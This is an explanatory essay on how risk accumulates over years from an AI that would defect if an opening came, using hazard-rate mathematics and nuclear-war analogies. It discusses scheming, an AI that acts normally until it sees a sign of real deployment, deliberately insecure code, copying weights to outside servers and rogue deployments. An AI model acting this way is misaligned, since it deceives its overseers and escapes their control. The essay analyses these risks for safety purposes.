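# Cumulative risk from an AI that would defect if the right opportunity came

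## How a hidden willingness to defect becomes a yearly risk

An AI system may behave well because its goals fit those of the people who run it, or because its goals conflict with theirs and it has not yet had a good opportunity to act on the conflict. The two cases look the same from the outside until such an opportunity comes, so years of good conduct cannot by themselves show which is true. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) calls the deceptive form of the second case scheming, "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda". Much of the research is about whether a given model has such conflicting goals. A separate question is how much danger builds up if it does and people keep running it for decades.

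A *latent disposition to defect* is a lasting willingness to act against developers or users under some conditions, which does not show while those conditions are absent. *Defection* is an attempt by an AI to escape, sabotage or override human control, whether or not it succeeds. An *opening* is a situation that could set the disposition off, whether a chance trigger or a real opportunity to succeed. An AI can have such a disposition without having an inner life. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that a system need only behave as if it were reasoning strategically. Their example is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode during them.

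The AI also needs people. AI Impacts, a research group, says current systems depend on a grid with human-run power plants, a steady supply of spare parts, and specialised chips that wear out after about five to seven years. Engineers carry much of the knowledge needed to make those chips in their heads. An AI that killed these people without first being sure it could do their work would risk its own survival. *Self-sufficiency* is the point at which AI systems could maintain their own power, chips and factories without human labour. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, says today's systems clearly lack the capabilities for it. Forecasts of when that will change differ widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives a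 median of fifty years.

An AI's dependence on humans rules out only some opportunities to defect. An AI doesn't need a chip factory to sabotage a safety experiment or to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a server outside its developer's control. Cotra also thinks it plausible that AI systems could take lasting control of the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks.

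### Three versions of the disposition

Quite different systems can fit the description "it would defect if an opening came", and the risk calculation is not the same for all of them.

In the simplest version, the model acts against its users when it happens to meet an unusual input or combination of circumstances that it was not looking for. Kovařík and colleagues describe a coding assistant of this kind, which has a fixed, independent probability of defecting on each input. At 1% per input and 10,000 uses, it would write deliberately insecure code about 100 times. It defects regardless of its odds of success, so the attempt may well come when it has little chance of working. This version fits a definition from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, quoted in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The definition treats misalignment as a latent property of a specific computation that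 a model performs in a given context, so the same model can be misaligned in one context and not in another.

A strategic AI, by contrast, waits until its odds of success are good. Kovařík and colleagues model it as a system that occasionally sees a "smoking gun", an observation that could only occur in testing or only in real use. If real use is likely enough to produce such an observation, the system's best policy can be to comply with everything until it sees one, which they call waiting for a green flag. Until then, it makes no slips that anyone could notice. *Patience* means declining to defect now because a later attempt is expected to do better. How long it would last is in dispute. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, thinks the wait could last decades, while *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that waiting is itself risky for the AI and may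 push it to act early.

A strategic AI can also misjudge its chances. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), an early account of how a trained system might come to feign good behaviour, allows that such a system might mistakenly believe it has an opportunity to defect. Some attempts will fail for that reason alone.

The model may also have no such disposition at all. Kovařík and colleagues start their worked example from a 50% probability that the AI is misaligned. This probability reflects the developers' uncertainty about their particular model, not how often opportunities to defect arise. It can be combined with either a chance trigger or a strategic disposition.

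Developers publish judgments on this point and distinguish between kinds of misalignment. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model has no dangerous coherent misaligned goals and only limited, context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic wrote that it did not believe a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had dangerous coherent goals, though it had seen a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly "flip a switch" and begin seriously harmful scheming. It added that when bad behaviour disappears after training, the model may just have learned to conceal it better. Given evidence like this, a probability between zero and one seems the honest way to express the doubt.

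### From a rate to a total

The tools for adding up such a risk come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they die or break. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Engineers call it the failure rate, as IEEE's *Hazard Function* notes. Because of that condition, a hazard rate for 2050 describes an AI that has reached 2050 without defecting, and it can stay high even when few such AIs are left.

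Add the hazard rate up over a period and the result is the *cumulative hazard*, written H. At a steady 1% a year, H is 0.01 after one year and 0.1 after ten. H is not yet a probability. It can pass 1, which no probability can. To turn it into one, cut the ten years into a great many short slices. The chance of getting through a slice without the event is one minus a sliver of hazard. Getting through the decade means getting through every slice, so these chances multiply, and as the slices shrink the product approaches e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. This is the *survival probability*, the chance that the event has not happened by the end of the period. The chance that it has happened is whatever remains:

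P = 1 − e^(−H)

The chance of the event over a period is one minus e raised to the power −H, where H is the hazard rate added up over that period. For ten years at 1% a year, this gives 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, compared with 10% from simply adding the yearly rates. The gap is small because H is small, and it widens as H grows.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies this method to AI, with irreversible loss of human control as the event. Twelve months at a hazard of 0.01 each, for example, add up to 0.12, which makes the event about 11% likely. A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Gan also separates the danger of training a stronger model, which comes with each gain in capability, from the danger of using a model of a given capability, which grows each month the model stays in use. A latent disposition to defect belongs mainly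 to the danger of use, because a model that runs longer has more opportunities to defect.

The time period in a risk estimate matters as much as the percentage. Gan discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk from each frontier company at, for example, 1% a month. Over a decade, that would compound to about 70%, compared with about 10% for a risk of 1% a year.

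### Openings, willingness and success

A single yearly figure hides where the risk comes from. For an AI with a latent disposition it breaks into three factors:

yearly hazard of successful defection = openings per year × chance of acting on an opening × chance that the attempt succeeds

The multiplication rests on a standard result. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, derives it for a species struck by disasters at a yearly rate λ, each with a probability p of wiping it out. The species survives t years with probability e^(−pλt), so only the product of p and λ matters. Here, openings to defect take the place of disasters, and p is the probability that the AI acts on an opening multiplied by the probability that the attempt then works.

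The numbers in this example are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates. If an opening to defect comes once every five years on average (0.2 a year), the AI acts on one opening in ten, and half of its attempts succeed, then the hazard of successful defection is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1% a year. The hazard of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds, is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2% a year.

For a strategic AI, the factors depend on one another, so multiplying their averages can give the wrong risk. Suppose that half of all openings offer a 90% chance of success and half offer 10%. The average is 50%, as in the illustration. But an AI that can tell them apart, and still acts on only one opening in ten, will choose openings with a 90% chance, which raises the hazard of success to 1.8% a year. The last factor should therefore be the chance of success when the AI acts. For a chance trigger,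 which fires regardless of the odds of success, the average is good enough.

The same dependence changes how safeguards affect risk. If a model's attempts are triggered by chance, halving the odds of success halves the number of successes, but the rate of attempts stays at 2% a year. A strategic AI that notices the worse odds may also make fewer attempts, which lowers the risk for now but does not change its disposition to defect.

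### Attempts and successes

A figure such as "1% a year" means little unless it is clear whether it counts attempts to defect or successes. In the illustration, attempts are only twice as common as successes. If safeguards stopped 999 attempts in 1,000, the hazard of an attempt would still be 2% a year, but the hazard of a success would be 0.002%. Quoting the 2% as the risk of catastrophe would overstate it by a factor of a thousand, though it would be a worse mistake to treat the 0.002% as proof that the model had no wish to defect.

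METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* separates the two in its assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, sorts its evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether attempts could succeed, given the safeguards). It concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. "Success" therefore needs a definition too, because an AI that runs unnoticed on a few company servers has succeeded at something but is still far from the irreversible loss of control in Gan's model.

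Attempts also matter because people can react to the ones that fail. *Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for arguing that an AI system is safe to deploy, considers a strict policy under which developers withdraw all their AI systems after catching one clear and competent attempt at catastrophe, and redeploy them only after approving a new safety argument. A catastrophe then requires an attempt to succeed before any is caught. The framework therefore assesses the probability of at least one competent attempt during the deployment, and then the probability that one succeeds before any is caught.

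In the running example, if developers notice every failed attempt and retire the AI for good after the first, the total chance of success is half the chance that the AI ever makes an attempt.

| Period | At least one attempt | Success, if failures change nothing | Success, if the first failure ends the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 years | 18% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
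| 100 years | 86% | 63% | 43% |

Over ten years the policy barely reduces the risk, because a second attempt is unlikely in that time anyway. Over a century it removes about a third of the risk, and the total can never pass 50%, however long the AI runs. The policy works only if people recognize failed attempts instead of mistaking them for ordinary bugs.

### The question, stated exactly

From here on, the example is the 1% yearly chance of successful defection. This figure is for one AI that certainly has the disposition to defect, and it assumes that failed attempts change nothing. Running many copies could change the figure a great deal. Whether 1% a year is tolerable depends on how long the period is and how much total risk people will accept.

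Suppose they will accept a 10% cumulative risk. Then H must stay at or below −ln(0.9), about 0.105, however long the period. Over ten years, that allows an average hazard of about 1.05% a year, just above the 1% in the running example. Over a century, it allows about 0.1% a year, a tenth of that example's rate. If the risk is to stay within 10% for ever, all future hazard must sum to no more than 0.105. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) state in *Existential Risk and Growth* that, in general, humanity's chance of surviving existential risk for ever is above zero only if the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite.

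If it is uncertain whether the model has the disposition, the cumulative hazard H can be higher for the same limit on total risk. If the probability that it does is 50%, the total risk is half of 1 − e^(−H), so H can rise to about 0.22 before the total reaches 10%. If that probability were below 10%, the total would stay below 10% for ever, whatever the hazard rate. But few people would claim such confidence about a system whose good behaviour is ambiguous evidence of its disposition, and many would want a limit well under 10%. Unless the probability is below the chosen limit, whether the total risk stays under that limit over ten years, a century or for ever depends on the hazard rate and how it changes over time.

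## The view that any lasting willingness is eventually acted on

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate never changes. Suppose a model has a latent disposition to defect that nobody trains away, the model keeps running, and opportunities keep arising at the same average rate. If the yearly hazard is h, the cumulative hazard after t years is ht, and the survival probability is e^(−ht). For any h above zero, however small, this probability approaches zero as t grows. On this view, an AI with a lasting willingness to defect will eventually act on it, though the date is uncertain.

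Defection can be a long way off. The table gives the chance of defection under three constant rates and, for each rate h, the time until that chance reaches one half (0.693 divided by h).

| Hazard rate | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | about 6,900 years |
| 0.1% a year | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% | about 690 years |
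| 1% a year | 9.5% | 26% | 63% | about 69 years |

If h is constant at 1% a year, a model that has behaved well for fifty years is as likely to defect in its fifty-first year as it was in its first. A long clean record may change what people believe about h, but if h is constant, the record does not lower it.

### Why assume a constant rate?

The case for assuming a constant rate of opportunities to defect is that they depend on events outside the model that no one can date in advance, such as a misconfigured server, a war, or layoffs in the team that monitors the logs. A forecaster with no reason to think an opportunity is more likely in 2041 than in 2057 may as well give both years the same probability. The model's willingness to defect also has no obvious reason to fade by itself, because its weights don't change unless someone retrains them.

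Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor emeritus who co-invented public key cryptography, reasons this way about nuclear war. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he estimates that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the nuclear risk of the past sixty-six years, in about 0.13% of the time. He knows, then, that the rate of risk has varied widely, but he has little or no idea when the next such month will come, so he uses a model with a constant rate for the future.

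The argument works even if the rate varies, as long as it never falls below some positive minimum. Suppose the hazard swings between 0.1% and 5% a year. Then the cumulative hazard after t years is at least 0.001t, and the survival probability is at most e^(−0.001t), which goes to zero as t grows. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to argue that the rate falls toward zero fast enough for the total hazard over all future time to be finite.

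### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear-armed states are willing to use their weapons under some conditions, and none has used one in war since 1945. Hellman contrasts the views of two former US defense secretaries on how long that can last. James Schlesinger thought the United States would need nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity". Robert McNamara made the constant-hazard argument that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations".

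To decide between them, Hellman treats each year since 1955 as the toss of a coin, where heads means a nuclear war. The coin has landed tails sixty-six times in a row. He can't infer much about how rare heads is from that alone, so he also looks at how the coin landed. If it fell flat on tails every time, it is probably weighted heavily towards tails. If it sometimes teetered on its edge first, as it did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, heads is more likely than the run of tails alone suggests. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. American destroyers forced Soviet submarines to the surface without knowing that they carried nuclear torpedoes, and according to a crew member, one captain gave orders to arm his torpedo before someone talked him out of it.

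Hellman takes this way of reading near misses from engineering and uses the Concorde as his example. Until July 2000 no Concorde had killed a passenger, so it looked far safer than ordinary jets when judged by fatalities. But its tyres failed ten to a hundred times as often as theirs, and more than a tenth of those failures pierced a fuel tank. The fatal crash happened in four steps: a tyre burst, a tank ruptured, a fire started, and the aircraft was lost. The first two steps had already happened on earlier flights, and anyone who had studied those incidents could have seen the danger before the crash.

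His yearly rate, though, comes from a cruder method, which is to rule out numbers that seem too high or too low. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, calculates that at 10% a year the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through sixty years without a nuclear war, so 10% is almost surely too high. At 0.1% a year, current policies could continue for about a thousand years before war became likely. But one crisis on the scale of 1962 in sixty-six years suggests about fifteen in a thousand years, and Hellman thinks at least one of those would probably end in war, so 0.1% is too low. That leaves 1% a year as an order of magnitude, by which he means anything from about a third of a percent to 3%. A child born today who lives to eighty-five would have a 25% chance of seeing a nuclear war at the bottom of that range and a 92%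 chance at the top.

Luisa Rodriguez reached a similar figure by another route in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019). She took a simple average across several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| One war with nuclear weapons in the 74 years since their invention | 1.4% |
| 2008 survey of experts, for a nuclear war that kills at least a million people by 2100 | 0.39% |
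| 2005 survey of experts by US Senator Richard Lugar, for a nuclear attack within ten years | 2.2% |
| Forecasters with strong track records, for a deadly nuclear attack by a state before 2021 | 0.40% |
| Average | 1.1% |

Rodriguez warns that the result is "deceptively precise". The 1.4% is based on 1945, when only the United States had the bomb, so nobody could retaliate in kind. The surveys asked about different events over different periods. To turn a forecast such as "20% within ten years" into 2.2% a year, she had to assume that each year's risk is independent of the others, which she concedes in a note isn't true. Her 1.1% is no evidence that the rate is constant, because the conversion assumes it is.

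People still use this argument. In July 2026 the physicist David Gross put the chance of nuclear war at about 2% a year and the half-life of civilization at 34 years, in a warning published by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026). In an interview for Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’* (2026), he compared the danger to the decay of a radioactive atom and said, "The probability accumulates." He called about 35 years the mean lifetime, but that is the time by which the chance reaches one half. The mean wait at 2% a year is 50 years. The 2% is a guess that he reached by raising older expert estimates of 1%, because arms control has broken down since. NDTV quotes him calling the result "crude" and "not a rigorous estimate".

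### How much weight the numbers can bear

Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, a commentary from autumn 2022, argues against making such estimates at all. There have been too few nuclear wars to calculate a frequency. People can instead start from a subjective probability and update it as news comes in, but then nobody can settle a disagreement between two people who started from different probabilities. Kennedy put the odds in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in a hundred. Outside observers also hear public threats and miss the private efforts to calm things down, so their estimates tend to keep rising.

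The gap between Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates seriously weakens Hellman's lower bound. At Kennedy's one in three, the chance of getting through fifteen such crises is about 0.2%. At Bundy's one in a hundred, it is 86%, and a thousand years of deterrence no longer looks absurd. One crisis every sixty-six years adds about 0.5% a year to the risk on Kennedy's estimate and 0.015% on Bundy's. Hellman can fairly answer that estimates from the time need revising in light of what came out later, such as the torpedoes and the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons on Cuba. That evidence makes one in a hundred hard to defend, but it doesn't establish the right number.

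Attempts at more careful modelling still leave a wide range of estimates. Rodriguez cites an estimate by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler that puts the chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at a median of 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. Compounded over thirty years, the ends of that interval come to about 0.6% and nearly 90%. Baum, De Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A model for the probability of nuclear war*, maintain that the probability can in principle be quantified, but they don't estimate it because that would take more detailed analysis than a single paper allows. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) defends a modest use of forecasting, to help people understand and manage escalation.

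Some people who share Hellman's conclusion would rather not use his number. In *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, replies that people can twist quantitative estimates to support whatever they like, and that the near misses are alarming enough by themselves. Hellman answers that with even a rough number, both sides have to state what level of risk they would accept.

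For a latent disposition in an AI, the fragility objection applies to quoting 1% a year as though someone had measured it, but it doesn't refute the claim that the risk compounds. If the annual chance of defection, h, is positive and constant, the chance that the AI eventually defects approaches one over time, whether h is 3% or 0.003%. However, a range that wide doesn't help someone decide whether to run a model for thirty years.

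### Risk per period and cumulative risk

The philosopher David Thorstad approaches the same arithmetic from the other end, by asking how low the rate would have to be for survival over a very long time. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes *period risk*, the chance of catastrophe within one period such as a century, from *cumulative risk*, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole span. If the period risk is r and there are N periods, then

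cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N

This is the constant-hazard rule with time divided into blocks. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, observes that when the number of blocks, N, is very large, almost any risk per block, r, brings the cumulative risk close to one.

Thorstad is writing about human extinction, in response to a claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom imagines humanity living on Earth for another billion years and argues that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives. But a tiny change in cumulative risk can require an enormous change in the risk for every period. Thorstad calculates that for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting those ten million centuries, the risk per century must be about 1.6 in a million (his formula,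 solved exactly, gives about 1.8). Many researchers in this field put the risk for the present century at 15 to 20%, roughly a hundred thousand times higher.

The same holds for an AI that stays willing to defect. Staying within the 10% limit on total risk requires an annual risk of no more than about 0.1% over a century, 0.01% over a thousand years, or one in ten million over a million years. No safeguard has a record that could support the last figure.

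Thorstad thinks people alive now should mostly reason about period risk, because they can lower the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but have little influence over the risk a million years from now. That seems right for a team running a model this year, which can change its monitoring but can't change what its successors do in 2126. However, if a board accepts a 1% chance of defection for the coming decade, and its successors accept the same chance every decade for a thousand years, the cumulative chance is about 63%, even though no board approved more than 1% for its own decade.

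### When an average misleads

If the risk of defection varies over time, a constant rate is at best an average. An average gives the right total for exactly the period it covers, but it can be badly wrong for a shorter or longer one. For example, one model might have a steady hazard of 1% a year, and another a hazard of 10% a year for its first ten years and none afterwards. Both average 1% a year over a century, so each has a cumulative hazard of 1 and a 63% chance of having defected by the end of it. But after ten years the chance is 9.5% for the first model and already 63% for the second. After two hundred years it is 86% for the first and still 63% for the second. Similarly, if the hazard jumps when AI systems reach self-sufficiency, an average from the years before will understate the risk afterwards.

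When the yearly rate of defection is uncertain, compounding its expected value overstates the danger, and the error grows with time. Suppose a model is equally likely to have a 2% chance of defecting each year or no disposition to defect at all. The expected rate is 1% a year, which compounds to a 63% chance of defection within a century. The correct figure is 43%, and it never passes 50% over any period.

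The political scientist Joseph Nye also objects that the years aren't independent. In The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), he argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely in 1962, which frightened leaders into behaving more carefully. Human affairs, he writes, are "more like loaded dice" than coin flips, since one throw can change the odds on the next. Something similar could happen with AI if a failed attempt to defect led developers to tighten their controls. But this would reduce the long-run risk only if the added caution lasted. If it faded and the yearly risk rose again, that risk would still have a minimum above zero, and the long-run conclusion would stand.

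### Certainty in the limit and risk over decades

The argument is mathematically sound. If the risk of defection per unit of time stays above some positive minimum and the model keeps running, the chance that it eventually defects approaches one. A critic therefore has to dispute the premise that these conditions hold. Developers might retire or retrain the model, opportunities to defect might become rarer as safeguards improve, or the AI might become less willing to act on the ones it gets. Whether any of these happens is a factual question about how people run AI systems, which the mathematics can't settle.

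Even if the premise is true, only an attempt to defect becomes certain in the long run. The AI may never succeed if developers end the deployment after its first failed attempt.

The word "eventually" can also lead people to confuse certainty over infinite time with certainty in the near future. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", but none occurred. To make a war even 99% likely within ten years, the hazard would have to be about 46% a year, far above anything Hellman or Gross proposes. At a hazard of 0.01% a year, a model that runs for thirty years has a 0.3% chance of defecting. Defection may be certain in the limit, but at that rate it would probably take thousands of years.

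Hellman and Gross both use the shorter horizon when they discuss what to do. Hellman estimates the risk for the next year and thinks it reasonable to extend that estimate over several decades, but not over a million years, because too much will have changed. He also suggests that the acceptable yearly risk might fall over time, since a level that is intolerable for a century may be tolerable for a decade. Gross would accept 0.1% a year for now because it would give humanity a few hundred years to solve more of its problems. At that rate, the chance of war within three hundred years is still about 26%, so his proposal makes sense only if people use the time to lower the rate further.

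## The view that a falling rate keeps total risk small

The argument that defection is eventually certain depends on a hazard rate that never drops below some positive minimum. If the rate keeps falling fast enough, the total risk over all future time can be small. Joseph Nye, in the article that compares human affairs to loaded dice, reports a calculation of this kind by the physicist Richard Garwin. Garwin supposed that the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year and that people cut it each year to 80% of the previous year's level. The chance that a nuclear war ever happens is then about 5%.

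The yearly chances form a geometric series: 1%, 0.8%, 0.64%, 0.512% and so on. If the first term is a and each term is r times the one before, with r less than 1, the series adds up to a/(1 − r), which here is 0.01/(1 − 0.8), or 5%. This sum slightly overstates the probability of war, because a first war in year three requires that none happened in years one and two. Multiplying the chances of avoiding war in each year and subtracting the result from 1 gives the correct figure of about 4.9%. About two thirds of the total risk falls in the first five years, and nearly nine tenths in the first ten.

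The same calculation applies to an AI with a latent disposition to defect. If its chance of defecting successfully starts at 1% a year and falls by a fifth every year, the chance that it ever succeeds is 4.9%, compared with 63% over a century at a constant 1% a year.

Total risk depends heavily on how fast the rate falls. The total hazard is the starting rate divided by the fraction by which it drops each year, so starting from 1%, a drop of 10% a year gives a total risk of 9.5%, a drop of 5% gives 18%, and a drop of 1% gives 63%. To keep total risk within 10% forever from that starting rate, the rate has to fall by at least 9.5% a year. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) analysed this kind of model in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, for any starting probability and any yearly reduction. A constant reduction factor always leaves the eventual probability of war below one. They found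 the reduction factor especially significant in their numerical trade-offs between it and the starting probability.

They also found that if the yearly reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate, the probability that the event eventually happens goes to one. Suppose people cut a 1% hazard by 20% in the first year, 16% in the second, 12.8% in the third, and so on, as the easy improvements run out. The hazard keeps falling, but only toward about 0.35% a year. After ten years the two cases still look similar, with a 5.6% chance of the event here and 4.4% on Garwin's assumptions. After a century the chance is 31% here and 4.9% on Garwin's assumptions.

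### When the total stays finite

Surviving forever is possible only if the hazard adds up to a finite total over all future time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply this condition to civilization as a whole. In their simplest model, the hazard of existential catastrophe depends on the level of technology and is positive at every level. If technology stops advancing, the hazard stays constant, so catastrophe is eventually certain, even at a level of technology that looks fairly safe. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then than it is today, but the world would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the past century again. If this happened enough times, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

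Freezing the safeguards on an AI with a latent disposition to defect, once the yearly risk seems acceptable, is the equivalent of stagnation. If the risk stays at 0.1% a year, this policy is reasonable for a decade, over which the total risk is about 1%, but not for five centuries, over which it is about 39%.

Continuing to fall isn't enough either. Take two hazards that both start at 1% a year, with t as the number of years from now:

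0.01/(1 + t)² adds up to 0.01 over all time

0.01/(1 + t) adds up to 0.01 × ln(1 + t), which grows without limit

Both rates fall towards zero. Under the first, the total risk over all time is 1%. The second falls to half its starting value after one year and about a hundredth after a century, yet the event is still certain to happen eventually, because each tenfold drop in the rate is offset by a tenfold increase in the time it applies. The years from 10 to 100, from 100 to 1,000 and from 1,000 to 10,000 each add about the same hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that, in general, a hazard that falls in proportion to 1/t^κ has a finite total only if κ is greater than 1.

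The Weibull distribution, a standard model in survival analysis, describes another hazard that falls without a finite total. Its cumulative hazard is

H = (t/s)^k

where s sets the time scale and k, the shape, sets how the hazard changes. At k = 1 the hazard is constant. Above 1 it rises with time, as it does for a part that wears out, and below 1 it falls. But t^k grows without limit for any positive k, so a Weibull hazard with a shape below 1 falls for ever and still makes the event certain.

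The table compares these cases. The Weibull row has a shape parameter of 0.6 and is scaled so that the chance in the first year is 1%.

| Hazard | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% a year | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Falls by 20% each year | 4.4% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Falls by 20%, then 16%, then 12.8%... | 5.6% | 31% | 97% | 100% |
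| 0.01/(1 + t)² | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.01/(1 + t) | 2.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 100% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 3.9% | 15% | 47% | 100% |

The last column is a poor guide to the others. The hazard 0.01/(1 + t) has an infinite total, but for the first 150 years or so it is safer than Garwin's, whose total is finite. Its cumulative risk takes about 38,000 years to reach 10% and about 10^30 years to reach 50%, so the infinite total is irrelevant to a decision about how to run an AI for thirty years.

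A finite total can also be far too large. A rate that starts at 1% and falls by 1% of its value each year satisfies the condition for long-run survival, yet gives a 63% chance of eventual catastrophe. Meeting the condition shows that survival is possible without showing that the risk is tolerable. For a decision about decades, the area under the hazard curve over those decades matters, and the curve's behaviour at infinity hardly does.

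### What the data on AI failures show

Researchers have argued about the shape of a hazard in real AI data, though that hazard is failure at a task rather than defection. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared AI agents' success on tasks with the time people need to do them. The main result for each model is its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter.

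Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard explains this pattern. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This would happen if a task were a long chain of steps and a mistake at any step ruined the whole task. The model predicts that an 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as a 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the horizons were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Humans did better on long tasks than the model allows. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual success rate at twelve hours was above 20%.

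Gus Hamilton then refitted the data with a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter, k, allows the hazard rate to rise or fall over time. Every model had a k below 1, so the hazard seemed to fall as a task went on. In February 2026 Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and wrote that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He put the typical k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. He was much less confident about very high reliability. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but the data aren't enough to show which is right, and the Weibull puts the task length for 99% success at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies.

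Ord also warned in a footnote to his original paper that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, averaging them produces a curve that looks like a falling hazard even when the hazard within every task is constant. Suppose half of tasks are hard, so that an agent's success rate on them halves with every ten minutes of length, and half are easy, so that it halves only every ten hours. The agent then succeeds on 47% of one-hour tasks. A constant hazard would predict 22% on two-hour tasks, but the agent manages 44% without becoming more reliable as it works, because almost all its successes at both lengths are on easy tasks. The same kind of averaging can make a rate of defection appear to fall when only people's uncertainty about it has changed.

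Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that this is a serious problem for the Weibull result. Zhao simulated data with a constant hazard within every task and varying difficulty between tasks. The Weibull fit to these data gave a shape of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that Ord had found persuasive. More generally, a fitted shape below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

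Running the same task several times helps to separate the explanations. If tasks of a given length vary widely in difficulty, two runs of the same task will usually end the same way. In Zhao's model, if the hazard within tasks is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the two successes are more likely, the hazard is rising, and if they are less likely, it is falling. Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no AI model whose data clearly showed a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's earlier release, comparing runs from separate batches pointed to a rising hazard.

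That last finding is fragile. Zhao lists several assumptions that the data can't verify, including that difficulty varies by the same amount at every task length and that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. In METR's newer release, only three of the five strongest models that could be tested this way gave the same result, and none of the ten did when Zhao used only tasks with directly measured human times. So the claim of a decline has lost its main support, though Zhao's work doesn't show that the claim is false.

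These studies measure task failures, such as breaking a build or misreading an instruction, rather than attempts to escape or override anyone. They also measure hazard per minute of human work within a task, while the risk from a latent disposition builds up over years of use. Even if agents did become less likely to make mistakes as a task went on, that would be no reason to expect an AI with conflicting goals to abandon them by its tenth year. And a Weibull hazard with a shape of 0.6 has an infinite total over unlimited time, even though the rate keeps falling.

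### What could make a defection rate fall

The hazard of successful defection really declines only if something in the world changes to lower it. For the hazard to fall by 20% a year, its three factors (openings, willingness to act on them and odds of success) each need to fall by only about 7% a year. After ten years, each factor would be a little under half its starting value, and the hazard would be about a ninth of what it was. Sustaining this for a decade seems possible. Forecasting it for fifty years is much bolder, because each factor would have to fall to about 2% of its starting value.

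Better alignment would lower the chance that the AI acts on an opportunity to defect, but developers would have to retrain the running model to achieve this. Research can also lower the hazard of later models. Better detection lowers the chance that a defection succeeds and may discourage a strategic AI from trying, but the hazard can return to its old level if the company later cuts the monitoring budget.

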